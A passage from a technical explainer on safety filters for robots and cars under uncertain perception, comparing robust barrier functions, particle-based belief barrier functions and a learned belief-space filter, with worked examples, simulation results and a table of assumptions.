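Lr + σ/√n

where n is the number of training examples within a distance r of that state. The first term allows for differences between the state and its neighbours, and the second for noise in the training labels. With 100 nearby examples instead of 25, the second term halves. Designers can therefore collect more examples of the states in which the filter tolerates the least error.

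This formula is a simplified model of perception errors. The paper's appendix supports it for a method that averages nearby training examples, but only with high probability and for one reading at a time. Research on neural networks usually concerns their average error, which does not limit the error in any particular state. The theory also assumes that each state always produces the same reading and that no two states produce the same one, so it does not cover glare that comes and goes or two corridors that look alike.

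The researchers tested the filter on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. In one test, they subtracted 0.2 from every measurement of its tilt. In the other, a model trained on 800 labelled camera images estimated its position and tilt. An ordinary barrier filter let the Segway leave the safe set in both tests, while the robust filter, which assumed an error of at most ε = 0.2, kept it inside. The paper shows only one run per filter in each test. In the camera test, the Segway stayed safe with the robust filter even though the error reached 0.201, slightly above the assumed bound.

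### When no command is safe enough

Suppose the car drives at 14 m/s and its estimated gap is 20 metres, but the true gap may be only 16. The robust condition requires braking at 6.3 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 5. The theory does not cover this case because it sets no limit on the size of a command.

Even arbitrarily strong commands may not help if the state is so uncertain that a command might push h in the wrong direction. A stronger command then only increases the required margin, so the system has to be safe without any intervention. Dean and colleagues derive the largest error at which a suitable command is sure to exist. Designers can use this bound to determine how accurate the perception must be.

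Designers often add a slack variable, the amount by which a command may violate the condition. The filter penalizes slack heavily, so it violates the condition as little as possible. In the example, full braking violates it by 3.6. With slack, the filter always returns a command, but it no longer guarantees safety. If the slack stays small, an earlier theoretical result can bound how far the system goes outside the safe set.

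When a shield blocks every action, it is obvious that a fallback is needed. But a filter with slack keeps issuing commands even when it has to relax the safety constraint, so engineers should make a large slack trigger an alarm.

### Limiting the risk under a belief

Like a support-based shield, the robust filter treats likely and unlikely errors alike. A belief barrier function instead applies the barrier condition to the whole belief, which must assign enough probability to safe states. If the gap is Gaussian with a mean of 20 metres and a standard deviation of 2 metres, the probability that it is below 16 metres is 2.3 per cent. Designers who accept a 5 per cent risk can raise the speed limit from 12.6 to 12.9 m/s.

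Vahs, Pek and Tumova introduced the method in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control* (2023), using a Gaussian belief from an extended Kalman filter, which adapts the Kalman filter to nonlinear systems. The Gaussian only approximates the true belief for such systems, and they left the approximation error to future work.

Their filter limits the risk only at each moment, and as with the interval shield, small risks can add up over a run.

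Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, extended the guarantee to the whole interval between two sensor readings. Their filter represents the belief with N particles and works as follows:

1. It moves each particle according to the motion model, and records the lowest value of h that the particle has had since the last reading.
2. It ranks the particles by this lowest value and keeps the best (N + 1)β of them, rounded up, where β is the required probability of staying safe during the interval.
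3. It finds the command closest to the proposed one that meets the barrier condition for every particle it kept.

With 8,000 particles and β = 0.99, the filter keeps 7,921 particles and ignores the 79 that came closest to danger or entered it. If the particles are independent draws from the correct belief, the argument behind conformal prediction shows that, with a probability of at least 0.99, the robot's true path is no more dangerous than the most dangerous path kept, which was safe throughout.

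Over M intervals the guarantee is β^M, which is 61 per cent for 50 intervals with β = 0.99. To guarantee 95 per cent over 50 intervals, β has to be about 0.999, and the filter needs at least 975 particles. (The formula that the paper prints for this conversion would allow a risk of 5.8 per cent in each interval, which seems to be a misprint.)

The proof also assumes that, at every moment, some command satisfies the condition for all the kept particles, and that a new reading never turns an acceptable belief into an unacceptable one. A reading could do this if it suddenly made a dangerous position likely, though Vahs and colleagues did not see this happen in their tests. The particles are independent draws from the correct belief only in the limit of infinitely many particles, and only if the motion and sensor models are right.

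### Staying safe without getting stuck

A filter can keep a robot safe but leave it unable to reach its goal, because its position estimate is too uncertain for it to pass an obstacle safely. Vahs and colleagues therefore added a controller that gathers information. A learned function measures how far the belief is from a precise position estimate, and the controller chooses commands that should reduce this value while keeping the robot close to its route to the goal. The safety filter then corrects these commands.

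They tested each part in 100 simulated runs of two tasks. In Lightdark, a robot on a line gets its most accurate position readings at the edge of the unsafe area. In Antenna, a robot on a plane measures only its distance from an antenna, so the same reading fits many positions.

| Task | Controller | Reached the goal | Stayed safe | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightdark | Steers to the goal | 51% | 100% | 51% |
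| | With safety filter | 51% | 100% | 51% |
| | With information gathering | 100% | 3% | 3% |
| | With both | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| | Better of two search-based planners | 66% | 79% | 56% |
| Antenna | Steers to the goal | 53% | 37% | 33% |
| | With safety filter | 5% | 98% | 5% |
| | With information gathering | 97% | 41% | 40% |
| | With both | 95% | 98% | 95% |
| | Better of two search-based planners | 0% | 100% | 0% |

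In Antenna, the safety filter alone raised the share of safe runs from 37 to 98 per cent, but the robot almost never reached the goal. Adding information gathering fixed this without making the robot less safe. The comparison with the search-based planners is less informative because they were built for a different objective, maximising a reward within a limit on expected cost.

In a third task, a robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls, and its bumper gave a wrong reading 1 per cent of the time. Vahs and colleagues had to lower β to 0.9, because otherwise the robot would not have moved from its initial belief. A run lasted up to ten seconds with five readings per second, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe for all 50 readings was 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. The robot stayed safe in 97 per cent of runs when it had to gather information quickly. With the weakest information-gathering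 requirement, the average path shortened from 7.2 to 3.1 metres, but only 89 per cent of runs were safe.

The researchers also ran the system on a platform that floats on air bearings, to simulate a spacecraft robot whose cameras have failed. The platform located itself by bumping into walls, and the filter updated its commands 50 times per second using 8,000 particles. In one scenario, the platform bumped into the top wall, passed through a narrow corridor, and bumped again to locate the goal precisely. These demonstrations show that the filter is fast enough for real hardware, but they are too few to measure a failure rate. Work on belief barrier functions continues, for example in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026).

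### Counting on what the robot will learn

Suppose a car can no longer stop before it reaches a person and has to pass on the left or the right. If the person might turn either way at any time, neither side is safe. But if the person has one fixed destination, and half a second of watching will reveal it, the car may still have time to choose the correct side. A filter that accounts for this future observation can count the present situation as safe, so it has to intervene less often than a filter that treats the uncertainty as permanent.

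Hu (2026) studies a belief-space safety filter in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*. In the simulated test case, a car meets a person who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider and may be heading for any of nine destinations. Seven numbers describe the physical state of the car and the person, and eleven probabilities describe the car's belief about the person. In the model, pedestrians move along the road at up to 2 m/s and riders at up to 8 m/s.

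When the probability of one kind of person falls below 0.2, the filter stops guarding against the movements that only that kind could make. A neural network estimates the smallest safety margin the car will have if it acts as well as possible and the person makes, at each step, the worst movement the filter still guards against. The estimate accounts for how the belief will change as the car observes the person. If the margin after the planned action would be too small, the filter switches to a fallback manoeuvre.

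In 1,000 simulated runs against a person trained to cause collisions, the car stayed safe in 94.3 per cent and completed its task in 99.8 per cent. With a filter that ignored learning, it stayed safe in only 77.7 per cent and completed its task in only 37.6 per cent. An exact version of that filter should be at least as safe as the one that accounts for learning, because it guards against more movements. But both filters were neural approximations, and training may have worked less well for the harder problem of guarding against every movement.

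### When the inference is wrong

If the filter rules out the person's true type, it stops guarding against movements the person may make. The original safety proof therefore assumes that the filter's set of possible movements always includes the person's actual one. Slow inference or a badly chosen threshold can break this assumption. The simulated person learned to move in ways that kept the car's belief close to uniform, so that the car could not identify the person's type in time.

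Hu measured the effect of wrong inference on safety in 20,000 simulated ten-second runs. The inference failed in 475 runs, of which 338 (71 per cent) were unsafe. Of the other 19,525 runs, 100 (about 0.5 per cent) were unsafe.

To restore a guarantee, Hu first drops the assumption that inference always works and uses these runs to bound the failure rate. With 438 unsafe runs, the Clopper–Pearson bound gives 99.999 per cent confidence that at least 97.34 per cent of runs are safe. Designers can raise the safe share to 98.7 per cent by requiring a larger safety margin at the start, but this excludes many situations in which the inference works well.

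Hu instead excludes only the situations in which the inference is likely to fail. A classifier, trained on a million simulated starting situations, predicts whether the inference will work for the whole run. If it predicts a failure, the car hands control to the driver or uses a more cautious filter. The classifier rejected 4.67 per cent of starting situations in the test data. Of 20,000 new runs from accepted situations, 107 were unsafe, which raises the certified share of safe runs to 99.21 per cent. Reaching the same level by using a larger margin everywhere would require rejecting far more situations. The inference had failed in 101 of the 107 unsafe runs, so better predictions of these failures could improve the result.

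The guarantee applies to one run and is an average over starting situations. Over 100 independent encounters, it allows the probability of staying safe throughout to fall to 45 per cent. It also holds only for people who behave like the simulated opponent. Hu expects less aggressive people to cause no more failures, based on experience rather than proof.

### Assumptions and promises compared

| Filter | Assumption about estimation error | Promise |
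|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues | Never exceeds a known bound | The system always stays safe |
| Vahs and colleagues | The particles are independent draws from the correct belief | Safe over M intervals with probability at least β^M |
| Hu | Errors occur as often as in the simulated tests | At least 99.21% of runs from accepted situations are safe, with 99.999% confidence |

The guarantee from Dean and colleagues fails if even one error exceeds the bound. The filter from Vahs and colleagues accounts for large errors if the belief gives them the right probability, but a wrong sensor model can make the filter ignore the particles closest to the true state. The guarantee for Hu's filter still holds when the filter makes wrong inferences, as long as they are no more frequent or harmful than in the tests. Nobody has compared the three on the same task, so their success rates do not show which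 is safest.

These methods also differ in what happens when engineers replace the planner. Wan and colleagues point out that a barrier filter defines the set of permitted commands all at once, so a planner cannot weaken it by trying many proposals, provided the filter knows the true state. The filter of Dean and colleagues keeps this property as long as the state error stays within its bound, because every command it permits is safe for every state the bound allows. Hu's test runs used only one planner, so a new planner requires new tests.

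The limit that Wan and colleagues proved for ambiguous readings applies to all three filters. Suppose a distance sensor has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and a car's proposed speed is 14 m/s, which is safe at a gap of 20 metres but not at 16. If a filter using a single reading permits this speed in at most 5 per cent of cases at 16 metres, it must forbid it in at least 27 per cent of cases at 20 metres. A second independent reading reduces this lower bound to 11 per cent. Slowing to 12.6 m/s removes the conflict, because that speed is safe at both distances.
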